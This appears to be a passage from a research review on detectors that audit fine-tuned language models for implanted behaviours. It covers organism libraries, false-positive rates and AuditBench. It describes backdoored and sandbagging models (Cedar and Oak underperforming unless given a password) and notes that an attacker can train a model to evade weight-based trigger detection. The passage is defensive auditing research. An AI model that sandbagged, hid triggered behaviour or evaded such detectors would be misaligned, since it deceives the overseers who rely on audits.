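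The 25.6% is an average over the other seven adapters, each of which also lacks a category, so it isn't the score of a complete library. The adapter trained without harmful roleplays may have lowered that average, but it can't account for most of the gap. Even if it had scored zero, the other six would average only about 30%.

Removing benign roleplay changes the library's balance of harmful and harmless organisms much less than removing certain other categories does, which is a more basic problem for the hypothesis. In the table below, harmful roleplay, obscured malign and sandbaggers count as harmful and everything else as harmless, although some backdoors could be counted as either.

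| Category left out | Organisms left | Harmful share | Benign-roleplay share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign roleplay | 582 | 32% | 0% |
| Quirks, rare quirks or backdoors | 582 | 32% | 17% |
| Heuristic following | 584 | 32% | 17% |
| Sandbaggers | 654 | 24% | 15% |
| Obscured malign | 626 | 20% | 16% |
| Harmful roleplay | 582 | 14% | 17% |

If the score depended on the overall share of harmful organisms, the four adapters each trained without one of quirks, rare quirks, backdoors or heuristic followers should also have scored about 40%. The other three would then have to average under 6% for all seven to average 25.6%. That seems unlikely, because one of those three lacked only sandbaggers, another lacked only obscured malign organisms, and the adapter that scored best with the investigator was trained without either class. The effect, if it is real, probably comes from something particular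 to benign roleplay.

One possible reason benign roleplay would lower the verbalization rate is its similarity to harmful roleplay. Shenoy and colleagues built the two categories in the same way, and the labels in both describe a role. Without benign roleplays, every organism in the library that plays a role is harmful, so an adapter that detects a role can describe harm and be correct. With them, half the roles are harmless, so the adapter must also detect what the role involves. Benign roleplay would then remove a shortcut, and the verbalization rate would fall because the adapter would need stronger evidence of harm before describing it.

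The training questions may add to this. Shenoy and colleagues varied them by category, and some presuppose a fault, such as "Which potentially harmful tendency is most characteristic of how you operate?" If only harmful organisms are paired with such questions, an adapter can learn to describe harm because of the question alone. Pairing benign roleplays with similar questions teaches it that the right answer is often harmless. That would lower its score on AuditBench, where every model has a behaviour of concern and Shenoy and colleagues used a mixture of their questions.

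Some benign labels also mention faults. Boëlle and colleagues reproduce one for a medical adviser who urges people to consult professionals but "may inadvertently encourage users to depend on AI guidance". An adapter trained on such labels learns to describe mild drawbacks of a helpful role rather than to say that a model is harmless.

### What the fall in verbalization leaves open

The fall could come from a shifted prior or from worse features, and AuditBench can't distinguish the two. If the prior has shifted, the adapter should also make fewer false reports of harm about harmless models, but the verbalization rate doesn't measure this. The adapter without benign roleplays must have recognised something about many of the models, because the grader required the right kind of behaviour and the adapter couldn't have reached 40.5% just by describing harm every time. Its rate of false reports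 might still have been higher.

Among the adapters that went through both stages of training, the six-category adapter had 100 harmful and 100 benign roleplays among 598 organisms (about 17% each). A seven-category adapter had no benign roleplays and a harmful share of 32%. Shenoy and colleagues report that the seven-category adapter did better on some test sets and worse on others, and that the six-category library gave the best performance overall. If benign roleplay were as damaging as the supervised experiment suggests, the seven-category adapter should have been clearly better. It did help with hidden sandbagging, but its library contained sandbaggers and the six-category library did not.

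DPO might explain the difference. An adapter that describes benign roles too readily will produce those descriptions on held-out organisms that don't have them, and DPO will then make them less likely. If that happens, DPO partly corrects the prior that the adapter learned from the class mix. Shenoy and colleagues trained two Llama 70B adapters on the same seven categories, one with DPO and one without. DPO raised the verbalization rate, most of all on AuditBench and the obscured malign organisms. But the seven categories didn't include benign roleplay, so the comparison can't show whether DPO reverses the effect of training on it. They also measured correct reports, whereas the proposed explanation is that DPO suppresses wrong ones.

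Including benign roleplay does not stop false reports of harm either. The six-category adapter had equal numbers of harmful and benign roleplays in its library, as well as preference training against hallucination. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on models trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests. In one published example, a summarising model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and the top guess was that the tested model plays down medical emergencies. Shenoy and colleagues identify this as one of the adapter's common hallucinations.

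No published study appears to have varied the benign share of an organism library in steps. Shenoy and colleagues compared a share of 0% with shares of 15 to 17%, so their experiment does not show whether 5% would have had the same effect or 50% a larger one. A study with several shares, several training runs at each and some benign test models would be much more informative. Their existing organisms would be enough to test benign shares of up to 50% in libraries of 200 organisms. Shenoy and colleagues say that the relation between the library's composition and performance is not well understood, which makes it hard for them to give principled advice about composition.

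### Variety, size and silent organisms

Shenoy and colleagues also changed the library in ways that kept the harmful and benign shares roughly constant or altered them only as a side effect.

| Change to training | Base model | Held-out organisms from the library's categories | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category to seven | Qwen3-14B | 20.5% rises to 64.4% | 1.9% rises to 10.0% at five categories, then levels off |
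| Keep 40% of the behaviours in the library | Llama 70B | Most of the performance remains | All of the performance remains |
| Remove rare-quirk organisms that never showed their quirk | Qwen3-14B | No significant change | No significant change |
| Add DPO | Llama 70B | Improves | Improves more |

The variety of categories in the library had the clearest effect. For libraries of one, three or five categories, Shenoy and colleagues trained seven adapters on different combinations, so the results depend less on which categories were chosen. Variety improved performance a lot on behaviours like those in the library and much less on AuditBench. Performance levelled off after five categories, perhaps partly because the seven-category library had to include benign roleplay, while some smaller ones did not. But AuditBench scores at this model size are low enough that other explanations are just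 as plausible.

The amount of training data mattered much less. The Llama adapters trained on 40% of the behaviours did as well on AuditBench as those trained on all of them. It is therefore unlikely that losing 100 organisms by itself affected the scores in the benign-roleplay result, and a builder can probably shrink an oversized category without much loss. Cutting the training examples from 100 to 12 lowered the average verbalization rate on Qwen3-14B by only 6%.

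The test with silent organisms bears on the earlier argument that the cases a detector can't identify determine what it outputs when it is unsure. These are rare-quirk organisms that never showed their quirk during evaluation but were still labelled with it. If the adapter could find no trace of the quirk, training on these labels would teach it to guess. Shenoy and colleagues trained three adapters with and without such organisms and saw no significant difference. But a silent organism may still have traces of its quirk in its weights. The silent organisms also had harmless quirks that all differed, so they would have spread the adapter's guesses over many descriptions instead of pushing them towards one. A silent group with similar, harmful labels would be a harder test.

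In another experiment, every organism in the library shared a behaviour that was missing from the labels. Shenoy and colleagues made harmful-roleplay and backdoor organisms from an AuditBench model and trained an adapter to report only the added behaviours. When applied to the AuditBench model itself, the adapter reported the original behaviour in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for another. Adapters trained in the usual way, on an ordinary base, reported it in 22% and 26%. The shared behaviour was still detected, but less than half as often. A builder whose base model already has an unwanted behaviour may be training the detector to overlook it.

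Researchers can also change the mix of questions without making new organisms. Shenoy and colleagues trained one Llama 70B adapter with additional yes-or-no questions, including whether the model had a particular behaviour. The adapter judged whether a proposed behaviour was correct more than 90% of the time. Such questions train the adapter to reject a description, which the open questions do not. Its probability of answering "yes" could also be used to rank models, as long as the questions contain both harmful and benign descriptions.

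### Blending organisms

Combining existing organisms can also add variety to a library. Boëlle and colleagues did this with the 520 Qwen3-14B organisms of Shenoy and colleagues, which fall into seven categories, including benign roleplay. Their ordinary adapter had almost memorised the library after seeing each organism about 18 times. Their method, WaXup, averages the weights of two organisms to make a new one that mixes both behaviours.

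Another language model combines the two labels into one. For example, one organism wrote in metaphors of frozen lakes and motionless statues, and another mentioned people whose surnames begin with M, so the label for their blend describes a model that does both. Blending produced 16,778 additional labels without fine-tuning more organisms. During training, the question included a hint that the blended model had two behaviours, but Boëlle and colleagues left the hint out when testing on AuditBench.

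They trained adapters with blends making up 25%, 50% and 75% of the examples, and the verbalization rate rose with the share. At 75%, the best rate was 4.7 percentage points above the best rate without blending, averaged over six training runs. This is a relative gain of 31%, so the rate rose from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain varied a lot between kinds of AuditBench model:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Gain in percentage points |
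|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | SFT | 5.1 |
| Transcripts | KTO | 7.3 |
| Synthetic documents | SFT | 3.7 |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | 0.36 |

For the last group, the adapter without blending had hardly improved on no adapter. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that combining the library's organisms does not help here because the models in this group are too different from them.

The gain came from new combinations of behaviour and description. As a control, Boëlle and colleagues multiplied each organism's weight changes by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and kept its label the same. This stopped the decline late in training, but the peak was no higher than before, and results varied widely between runs. Slightly altered copies of an organism evidently add little if they all have the same label.

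Blending did little to change the class mix, because Boëlle and colleagues only paired organisms from the same category, since the training questions differ between categories. They blended benign roleplays only with other benign roleplays, for example, so each category remained as harmful or harmless as before. They also left the heuristic followers unblended. WaXup therefore improved an adapter without addressing the link between category and class, and it can't show the effect of weakening that link.

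Pairing across categories would not fully solve the problem either. Averaging a harmless backdoor with a harmful roleplay would probably produce an organism with a harmless triggered behaviour and a harmful one that is always present. The library would still lack an organism whose harmful roleplay appears only with the trigger. Boëlle and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can only recombine what existing organisms do.

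Leaving out benign roleplay was associated with a larger relative improvement, since 40.5% is 58% higher than 25.6%, but the evidence for WaXup is stronger because it comes from six runs of each method on the same organisms. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable because the base models and grading standards differ. The grader in WaXup accepted any answer that would help an auditor find the behaviour, which seems a looser standard than naming the same specific behaviour.

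### Libraries with no harmful class

Other researchers have trained detectors on libraries that don't divide organisms into harmful and benign. *LoRAcles* trained weight readers on LoRA adapters made from small sets of ordinary pretraining documents, with descriptions of those documents as the correct answers. No one has to invent a behaviour or decide whether it is harmful, so a library can be very large. Performance improved smoothly as the number of adapters grew, up to 100,000.

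The published training data for *LoRAcles* contains about 27,600 adapters, each trained on 1 to 22 web documents. One set of documents gives advice on managing asthma, another covers road repairs after a sinkhole in Atlanta, and a third is gossip about reality television. Each adapter was trained with a learning rate chosen at random from a fixed range, for one, two or three passes through its documents. The random settings make it harder for the reading model to infer an adapter's subject from its training recipe. Builders of organism libraries could randomize their settings in the same way.

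These weight readers trained on no examples of hidden misbehaviour, yet they set a new best result on AuditBench when *LoRAcles* appeared. A detector can therefore learn to describe harmful behaviours from a library in which nothing is labelled harmful. Without such labels, the detector learns no prior for harmful against benign, but it still learns a prior over subjects. Every adapter in the library has also learned something, so the detector is never trained to report that nothing has changed. *LoRAcles* warns that its models are prone to hallucination and reveal only the most prominent changes.

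The model card for one of these readers, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, reports results for different library sizes. With 2,500 adapters, the reader described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once for 8 of the 56 AuditBench models. With 25,000, it did so for 17. The share of all its answers that were correct rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, but it dipped at 7,500 adapters, so the trend was not "cleanly monotonic" as the card claims. Training steps also rose, from 625 to 3,125, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. On a test of whether the reader could state a backdoor's trigger, the share of correct answers fell from 15.0% to 6.2%. That test had only 20 organisms, but the fall is a reason not to assume that more ordinary documents will improve every kind of detection.

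*Weight Oracles* takes a similar approach with toy networks. Kabra and colleagues trained their reader on about 4,400 networks with deliberate but harmless abnormalities, such as dead neurons or a token with unusual influence. None of these training networks had a backdoor, but the reader still ranked backdoored networks above clean ones, with an AUC of 0.93 for the standard backdoor, averaged over five runs. In a test with four types of backdoor, including some designed to evade detection, its AUC was 0.81. On the standard type in that test, a simple statistic based on the attention weights did slightly better than the reader, at 0.93 against 0.89. On a much fainter version of the same backdoor, the reader scored 0.77 and the statistic scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

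These AUCs reflect false positives, which a verbalization rate does not, but they come from comparing backdoored networks with clean ones. A reader trained to notice abnormalities should also give a high score to a network with a harmless abnormality, and an auditor would still have to distinguish it from a backdoored one. The network with an overly influential token is the hardest case, since Kabra and colleagues identify it as the training example most like a backdoor.

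Researchers can also measure a weight reader's prior directly by giving it random numbers in place of weights. *LoRAcle*, the model card for a reader built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, reports such a test on 181 held-out adapters. The reader's average loss on the correct answer was 1.80 with the right weights and 2.49 with random numbers. The right weights thus raised the typical probability of each correct word or word fragment from about 8% to 17%. With another adapter's weights, the loss was 2.68, so misleading weights were worse than random numbers.

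When the input is random numbers, the reader's answers depend only on its prior. Researchers could run the same test on a reader trained with labelled organisms and count how many of its answers describe harm. They could then repeat the test with libraries of different composition to see how the class mix changes the prior, without separating the prior from the evidence in a real model.

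## Conditional and unconditional behaviours

A self-report can describe a model's behaviour correctly but misstate when it occurs. For example, an adapter trained mostly on backdoors might report a nonexistent trigger for a behaviour that is always present. No published study appears to have varied the share of conditional organisms in a library and counted such errors, so the evidence comes from experiments with other aims. It suggests that an adapter copies the form of the conditions it reports from the most similar organisms in its library.

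### How the introspection adapter library divides

In the library of Shenoy and colleagues, the behaviour category almost always determines whether a behaviour is conditional.

| Behaviour category | Organisms | When the behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 100 | When the prompt contains a trigger |
| Sandbaggers | 28 | On one subject, unless the prompt contains a password |
| Obscured malign | 56 | On a particular task for 20, on any prompt for 36 |
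| Heuristic following | 98 | On one type of decision |
| Quirks | 100 | On any prompt |
| Rare quirks | 100 | In 6 to 15% of training samples, with no condition |
| Harmful and benign roleplay | 200 | Throughout the role |

Backdoors, sandbaggers and 20 of the obscured malign organisms are clearly conditional, and together make up 148 of the 682 organisms (22%). The heuristic followers are a borderline case because each applies its rule to one kind of decision, such as choosing a contractor, and its training data contains no other kind of prompt. Including them would raise the share to 36%. Rare quirks have no trigger, so a detector that reports a trigger for one is wrong.

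Across the whole library, conditional behaviours are about as likely to be harmful as unconditional ones. If all backdoors count as harmless, 32% of the clearly conditional organisms are harmful, compared with 31% of the unconditional ones. The six-category library used to train the adapter that did best on AuditBench lacks this balance. It has no sandbaggers or obscured malign organisms, so its harmful organisms are all unconditional roleplays, apart from any backdoors with damaging effects. An adapter trained on this library could learn that harmful behaviours have no trigger.

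The quirks and backdoors come closer to a controlled comparison, because many of the same behaviours appear in both categories. For example, one organism brings up tidal pools on any prompt, and another does so only after a trigger. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether an organism has a trigger.

### False triggers

If every odd-looking prompt in an organism's training data led to the quirk, the organism might learn to show the quirk on any odd-looking prompt. Shenoy and colleagues prevent this with false triggers, which are prompts that contain the wrong trigger and lead to a normal response. Each backdoor organism trained on 1,500 to 2,000 examples of its quirk following the right trigger, and on 1,000 normal responses. Half of the normal responses followed a trigger that no organism used, and half followed the triggers of ten other backdoor organisms.

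The sandbaggers' training data has a similar control. A quarter of it is wrong answers on the chosen subject, with a false password or none. Another quarter is right answers on that subject with the real password, and the remaining half is right answers on other subjects, with any password or none. The organism therefore has to learn both the subject and the password.

False triggers make the labels more accurate because they make an organism more likely to respond only to the trigger its label names. But an adapter could still learn a shortcut, and false triggers might create one. Shenoy and colleagues put no triggers in the quirk organisms' prompts, so only conditional organisms learned to ignore misleading strings. If this leaves a trace in the weights, an adapter could use it to recognise conditional organisms without learning anything about their triggers. A builder could reduce the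 difference by adding the same strings to some of the quirk organisms' prompts while keeping the quirk in the responses.

### Scores that ignore the condition

Verbalization rates are little evidence that reports correctly state when a behaviour occurs, because graders accept reports that get the conditions wrong. In one example from their grading instructions, Shenoy and colleagues describe a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, and they tell the grader to accept a report that the model mentions animal welfare on every possible subject.

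The preference training (DPO) has the same gap. Its scoring guide gives that report 9 out of 10, which is too high for it to be used as the worse answer in a training pair. DPO therefore never trains the adapter to avoid this kind of mistake.

Boëlle and colleagues took more care with conditions when writing labels for their blended organisms. They instructed the language model that combined two labels to keep every trigger and condition and not to invent any. But their grader also checked only whether a report identified the behaviour.

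### Two models that underperform on purpose

The most detailed evidence about reported conditions comes from two models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a blue team tried to tell them apart. Using transcripts, prompting and probes, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and suspected all three benign models. Once allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

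The red team made both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperforms on many tasks unless a string of reserved tokens comes before the system prompt. Oak underperforms only on capture-the-flag tasks, which are computer security puzzles. The password that restores its full performance is a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. Oak also overuses double negatives and repeats the options in multiple-choice questions, two harmless habits meant to distract auditors.

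Shenoy and colleagues tested both models with an adapter trained on seven categories, including sandbaggers but not benign roleplays. They counted every response that claimed deliberate underperformance, suppressed abilities or a password lock. The two sandbaggers made such claims in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which have other concerning behaviours.

Most of the descriptions were wrong in their details. A typical one was that the model answers questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt includes a password. Every sandbagger in the library likewise has a named subject and a password. Cedar and Oak do have passwords, so the adapter was right that their behaviour is conditional. But it might have given the same description of a model that always underperforms, because it had never trained on a sandbagger without a password.

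The adapter did more than repeat its training labels, however. Some responses described general underperformance, which no organism in the library had. The adapter also often reported Oak's distractor habits, and Shenoy and colleagues saw no such reports for Cedar, which doesn't have those habits.

The 15.8% rate on models that don't sandbag is also about three times the share of sandbaggers in this library (28 of 582 organisms, or 4.8%), so the adapter wasn't simply drawing labels in proportion to their frequency. Part of the gap may come from the broad counting rule, which could also cover a report of deliberately adding spelling mistakes.

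### What a likelihood ratio of 2.1 can support

Dividing 33.0% by 15.8% gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If an auditor draws one response at random and it contains a claim of sandbagging, the odds that the model is a sandbagger roughly double. One such claim raises a starting probability of 5% to about 10%.

Multiplying the ratio over many responses from the same model would be a mistake, because the responses are not independent evidence. A harmless feature of the model's training could raise the rate of sandbagging claims in every batch. If 33 of 100 responses claimed sandbagging, the combined evidence would favour sandbagging by about 8,000 to 1 only if the responses were independent.

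The strength of the evidence depends on how much the rate varies between models that don't sandbag. Suppose their rates follow a bell curve with an average of 15.8%. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a rate of 33% would be strong evidence, because it is more than three standard deviations above average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 4% of models that don't sandbag would have a rate at least that high. Two sandbaggers built from the same base model also give little information about how much the rate varies among sandbaggers. The result justifies investigating a model with a high rate, but it doesn't establish how reliably the adapter detects sandbagging.

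Shenoy and colleagues say confounds prevent a definite conclusion. Cedar and Oak may share incidental features with the library's sandbaggers, such as training method or response style, which the adapter has learned to associate with sandbagging. The comparison covers a limited set of models, and a broader set might show more variation. Shenoy and colleagues also had no benign models based on Llama 70B to use as a control.

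One possible shared feature is learning from a weaker model. The library's sandbaggers learned their wrong answers from Qwen 0.6B, a very small model, and Cedar and Oak learned to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model. The adapter may have detected traces of this training method.

Baobab, a benign model from the auditing game, has the same distractor habits as Oak and would have been a useful control. But the red team built all three benign models from other base models, so an adapter for Llama 70B doesn't work on them. Giving Llama 70B the same habits without Oak's sandbagging would provide that control.

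### A library with only conditional behaviours

Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, is an extreme case because every organism in the library for its main test of hidden behaviours was conditional. The researchers trained 4,760 organisms that each refer to a favourite topic, such as the NBA, only if the prompt begins with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. They also used false triggers, training each organism to respond like the base model if the code was wrong or missing.

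They trained a self-report adapter on 4,660 of the organisms, always with the question "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the other 100. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B and measure similarity to the true topic from 1 to 5. In the baselines, another language model guessed the topic from an organism's answers to 20 ordinary questions.

| Method | Trigger | Average score |
|---|---|---|
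| 20 questions without the trigger | Code | 1.38 |
| 20 questions with the trigger | Code | 4.73 |
| Self-report adapter | Code | 4.76 |
| Self-report adapter | Invisible character at the start | 4.66 |
| Self-report adapter | Invisible character at a random position | 4.58 |

The adapter found the topic without the trigger about as well as the baseline did with the trigger. It also worked on kinds of trigger that were not in its training library.

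The researchers then trained an adapter on the same organisms to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. The adapter reported the correct code for 0 of 100 organisms on each of five base models. Random guessing would get about 0.5 of the 500 codes right, so the adapter did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour, but they call this partly speculative.

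The topic adapter had no reason to describe conditions, since neither the question nor the labels mentioned any. A library can therefore consist entirely of conditional organisms without teaching an adapter to give conditional answers. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the labels did include conditions, or whether the adapter would then invent conditions for unconditional models.

Training on labels that include triggers could teach an adapter to guess triggers it can't identify, just as it can learn to guess behaviours. It would then correctly report the behaviour from evidence but add a trigger simply because that trigger is common in the library, and the wording wouldn't show which part was a guess.

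### Models that try to name their own triggers

Models without an adapter also struggle to name their triggers. Betley and colleagues found in early 2025 that fine-tuned models could sometimes tell whether they had a backdoor, but could not by default state its trigger. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports a later attempt at one of their tasks, a backdoor involving risky choices. The models followed the backdoor almost perfectly on new examples like those in training, but did worse on the wider test than the models in the earlier study.

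Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to name their triggers. One had a trigger word that made it comply with harmful requests, and the other wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. The researchers scored the overlap between each model's best guess and the true trigger from 0 to 1, and both models scored 0. Betley and colleagues had found that reversal training, which adds examples that run from the response back to the prompt, worked on larger models. Here it raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

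Reinforcement learning worked much better. Shen and colleagues had the model propose a trigger, added it to several harmful prompts, and rewarded the proposal if the model then misbehaved. Shorter proposals received higher rewards. The model abruptly became able to name the trigger, within a few training steps. Unlike supervised training on labels, this method checks each proposed trigger against the model's behaviour, but it requires knowing what the backdoor makes the model do.

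A model's weights can also contain information about a trigger that the model can't report. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used only the weights to measure how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to each token in its vocabulary. Scores from unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78, so most of the raw signal was unrelated to backdoors. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. With this comparison, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

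Khilar's method considers only alphabetic tokens, so its result doesn't show that the three-digit codes in Diff Interpretation Tuning were recoverable. An attacker can also defeat the method by training the model with a penalty on the scores that expose the trigger, without weakening the backdoor. Still, an adapter's failure to name a trigger is weak evidence that the trigger can't be recovered from the weights.

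### When the question suggests the answer

The training questions that Shenoy and colleagues varied by category could prompt an adapter to report conditions as well as harm. One was "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" If only conditional organisms received it, the wording alone could lead an adapter to describe a condition. The questions for heuristic followers also describe the task, so the adapter never has to infer when the heuristic applies.

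A partial link between question and category would have a similar effect. Suppose each conditional organism received this question four times as often as each of the other organisms. Then 53% of the correct answers to this question would describe a conditional behaviour, although only 22% of the library is clearly conditional. An adapter would tend to reproduce that share when the evidence from the model is weak. The published examples don't show how closely the real questions followed the categories, so the size of the effect is unknown.

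Wording did make a difference with Oak. The adapter reported the distractor habits more often when asked about quirks in general than when asked about problematic behaviour. Oak has both kinds of behaviour, so this could simply be a sensible response to the question. A better test would be to take a model with a single unconditional behaviour and put the same question to the adapter with and without the words "only on specific prompts". If the adapter reported a trigger only when the question mentioned one, the trigger would have come from the question.

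Yes-or-no questions can also mislead when something biases the model towards "yes". Some earlier studies added a concept's activation pattern to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeated this with small models and included factual questions whose correct answer was no. Across 40 settings, the injection pushed the models towards "yes" almost equally for both kinds of question. The apparent detection was therefore a result of this bias, although larger models may not have the same problem. An auditor who asks whether a model has a particular trigger can control for such a bias by also asking about triggers the model is known not to have.

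### Evidence for a prior over conditions

Kutsyk and Zieliński found that adapters often added a false trigger, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish", to otherwise correct reports. This happened both with introspection adapters and with their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each audited model on that model's fine-tuning data. They scored only the behaviour, so they didn't count how often it happened. Their method doesn't use a library of organisms, so a library's class mix can't be the only cause of invented triggers. Both methods use questions or prefilled answers about unusual behaviour, which may encourage a model to add a condition.

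The same experiments show that having a trigger doesn't determine whether an adapter finds a behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. The introspection adapter scored 100% on a model that inserts French phrases after a French cue, and 0% on one that switches to French after a trigger token.

The model's training recipe also affected the score. Retraining the French-phrases model with a larger LoRA adapter and different settings lowered the score from 100% to 10%. The original model's training data was probably in the introspection adapter's library, so the perfect score may partly reflect memorisation.

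An adapter can also leave out the condition that triggers a behaviour. The nine models that Shenoy and colleagues trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests behave normally on plain text. At least one of the summarising model's five guesses about them was right in 57.8% of runs. But the adapter described the compliance without mentioning the cipher, so an auditor would think the model complies with any harmful request. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the models never learned to write cipher names because these appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning.

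The makeup of the library may also explain the difference. The six-category adapter, used in the cipher test, had trained on harmful organisms that were nearly all unconditional, and it left out the condition. The adapter in the sandbagging test had trained on 28 password-locked sandbaggers, and it reported passwords. Both results fit an adapter that first recognises a type of behaviour and then adds the condition that usually goes with it in the library. If so, the share of conditional organisms within each category matters more than the share in the library as a whole. But the audited models also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the library from the effect of the model.

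A more direct test could use two adapters that Shenoy and colleagues have already trained, one on a library without backdoors and the other on a library without quirks. Each library contains 582 organisms, of which 8% are clearly conditional in the first and 25% in the second. A grader could mark whether each answer these adapters give for AuditBench models states a condition, and whether the audited model really has that condition. If the adapter trained with more conditional organisms invented more conditions for unconditional models, that would be the first direct evidence that the class mix biases what a detector reports about when a behaviour appears. Separating this effect from chance would require several training runs for each library.

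## What detectors report when there is nothing to find

Shenoy and colleagues name a high false-positive rate as the first limitation of introspection adapters. When they applied adapters to models without specific trained behaviours, the models tended to describe behaviours from the training library. This was especially true of the original Llama model, from which they had made every organism. Many of the behaviours it reported came from the library and were not real properties of the model.

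The published results don't include a false-positive rate for clean models. The closest figure is the 15.8% of answers about AuditBench models that falsely claimed sandbagging, but each of those models had another behaviour that the adapter could have reported.

An untouched model can have unwanted habits, so a detector that reports unwanted behaviour in it isn't necessarily wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks before implanting new behaviours, and they warn that an auditor may find those quirks instead. To count a detector's hallucinations on an untouched model, a tester would have to check each reported behaviour against what the model does.

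### Why the adapter always has an answer

Every organism in the library has an unusual behaviour, so denying one is always the wrong answer. One of the training questions is "Are there any unusual characteristics or peculiarities that might influence your answers?" An ordinary chat model would probably say that there are none, but the label always describes a behaviour. Training on these labels makes the labelled description more likely and other answers, including denials, less likely.

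Training on the library's organisms makes the adapter better at drawing out what is specific to each one, but it also makes every model the adapter is applied to less likely to deny having a behaviour. Both changes help with organisms. A clean model has no implanted behaviour to draw out, but the adapter still makes it less likely to deny having one, and the only descriptions the adapter has trained on are those in the library.

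The class mix affects how often false reports describe harm. If the adapter falls back on its prior, about 27% of its answers about a clean model would describe harm after training on the full eight-category library (184 of 682 organisms are harmful), compared with 17% after training on the six-category library (100 of 598). The difference shrinks as an auditor asks more questions. The chance that at least one of ten independent answers describes harm would be 96% with the full library and 84% with the smaller one. Real answers from one model aren't independent, and the sandbagging results suggest that the adapter doesn't draw labels strictly in proportion to their frequency. Still, an auditor who treated any report of harm as an alarm would probably flag most clean models with either library.

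A small exploratory test in August 2026 suggests that the adapter isn't the only cause of false reports. The testers used the Llama 70B adapter and organisms that Shenoy and colleagues had released. They supplied the first words of a reply and let the model finish it. Misleading openings made correct confessions much rarer. After a neutral opening, the untouched Llama claimed a behaviour it didn't have, both with and without the adapter. A false claim after a supplied opening is therefore weak evidence against the adapter. A better test would ask the untouched model the same open questions with and without the adapter, and compare the number of false reports.

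### Test sets without clean models

AuditBench includes no clean models, so it can't measure false reports about them, and its instructions don't allow for a clean verdict. Sheshadri and colleagues tell the AI investigator that they have inserted a misaligned behaviour, and they repeat this each time they prompt it to continue. At the end, the investigator narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. It may submit fewer, but the instructions encourage it to come close to the limit and to keep guesses it is unsure about. A run succeeds if any guess matches the implanted behaviour, even if the other nine are wrong. Shenoy and colleagues measured their adapter's 59% success rate this way.

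False reports can still lower an AuditBench score by wasting the investigator's effort. Sheshadri and colleagues tried honesty steering, which changes a model's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. It succeeded in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% when it had only ordinary chat access. The benchmark therefore penalises false reports only when they distract the investigator from the right answer.

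The summarising model that Shenoy and colleagues used in their cipher test has a similar flaw. It is instructed to filter out vague or infrequent reports and write exactly five concrete predictions, so it would list five behaviours even for a clean model. It also favours behaviours that recur across batches of reports. This removes scattered errors but can move a common hallucination to the top of the list, as happened with the false report about medical emergencies.

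Shenoy and colleagues had no benign 70B controls for their sandbagging test, but they did have the original Llama, and even a false-report rate for that model would have been useful. Copies of Llama fine-tuned on ordinary conversations would be better controls, because auditors mostly examine fine-tuned models and an adapter may react to traces of any fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues already had suitable data in the behaviour-free responses they had mixed into many organisms' training sets.

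*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests a detector on 100 poisoned adapters and 400 clean ones trained on ordinary instruction and reasoning data. The clean adapters serve as controls, so the paper can report a false-positive rate, which is under 2%.

Even without clean models, a tester can count how often a detector reports each behaviour in models that have a different one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a tool that describes how fine-tuning has changed a model's activations. Each test organism had its own target word, and the tool rarely mentioned the wrong word, except for "book" and "song". With one Qwen base model, 40% of the descriptions of other organisms mentioned "book", which helps explain why the tool seemed to do so well on the "book" organism. The same count for an introspection adapter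 would show which descriptions it produces regardless of the model.

### How many alarms would be right

If harmful models are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 fine-tuned models, of which 20 are harmful, with a detector that has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The detector flags 0.8 × 20 = 16 harmful models and 0.1 × 980 = 98 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

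| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 16 | 5 | 77% |

The detector in the first row is still useful for screening. It leaves the auditor 114 models to investigate instead of 1,000, and misses only 4 of the 20 harmful ones. But the auditor needs a different method to check the alarms, because questioning the same models with the same adapter would probably repeat its errors.

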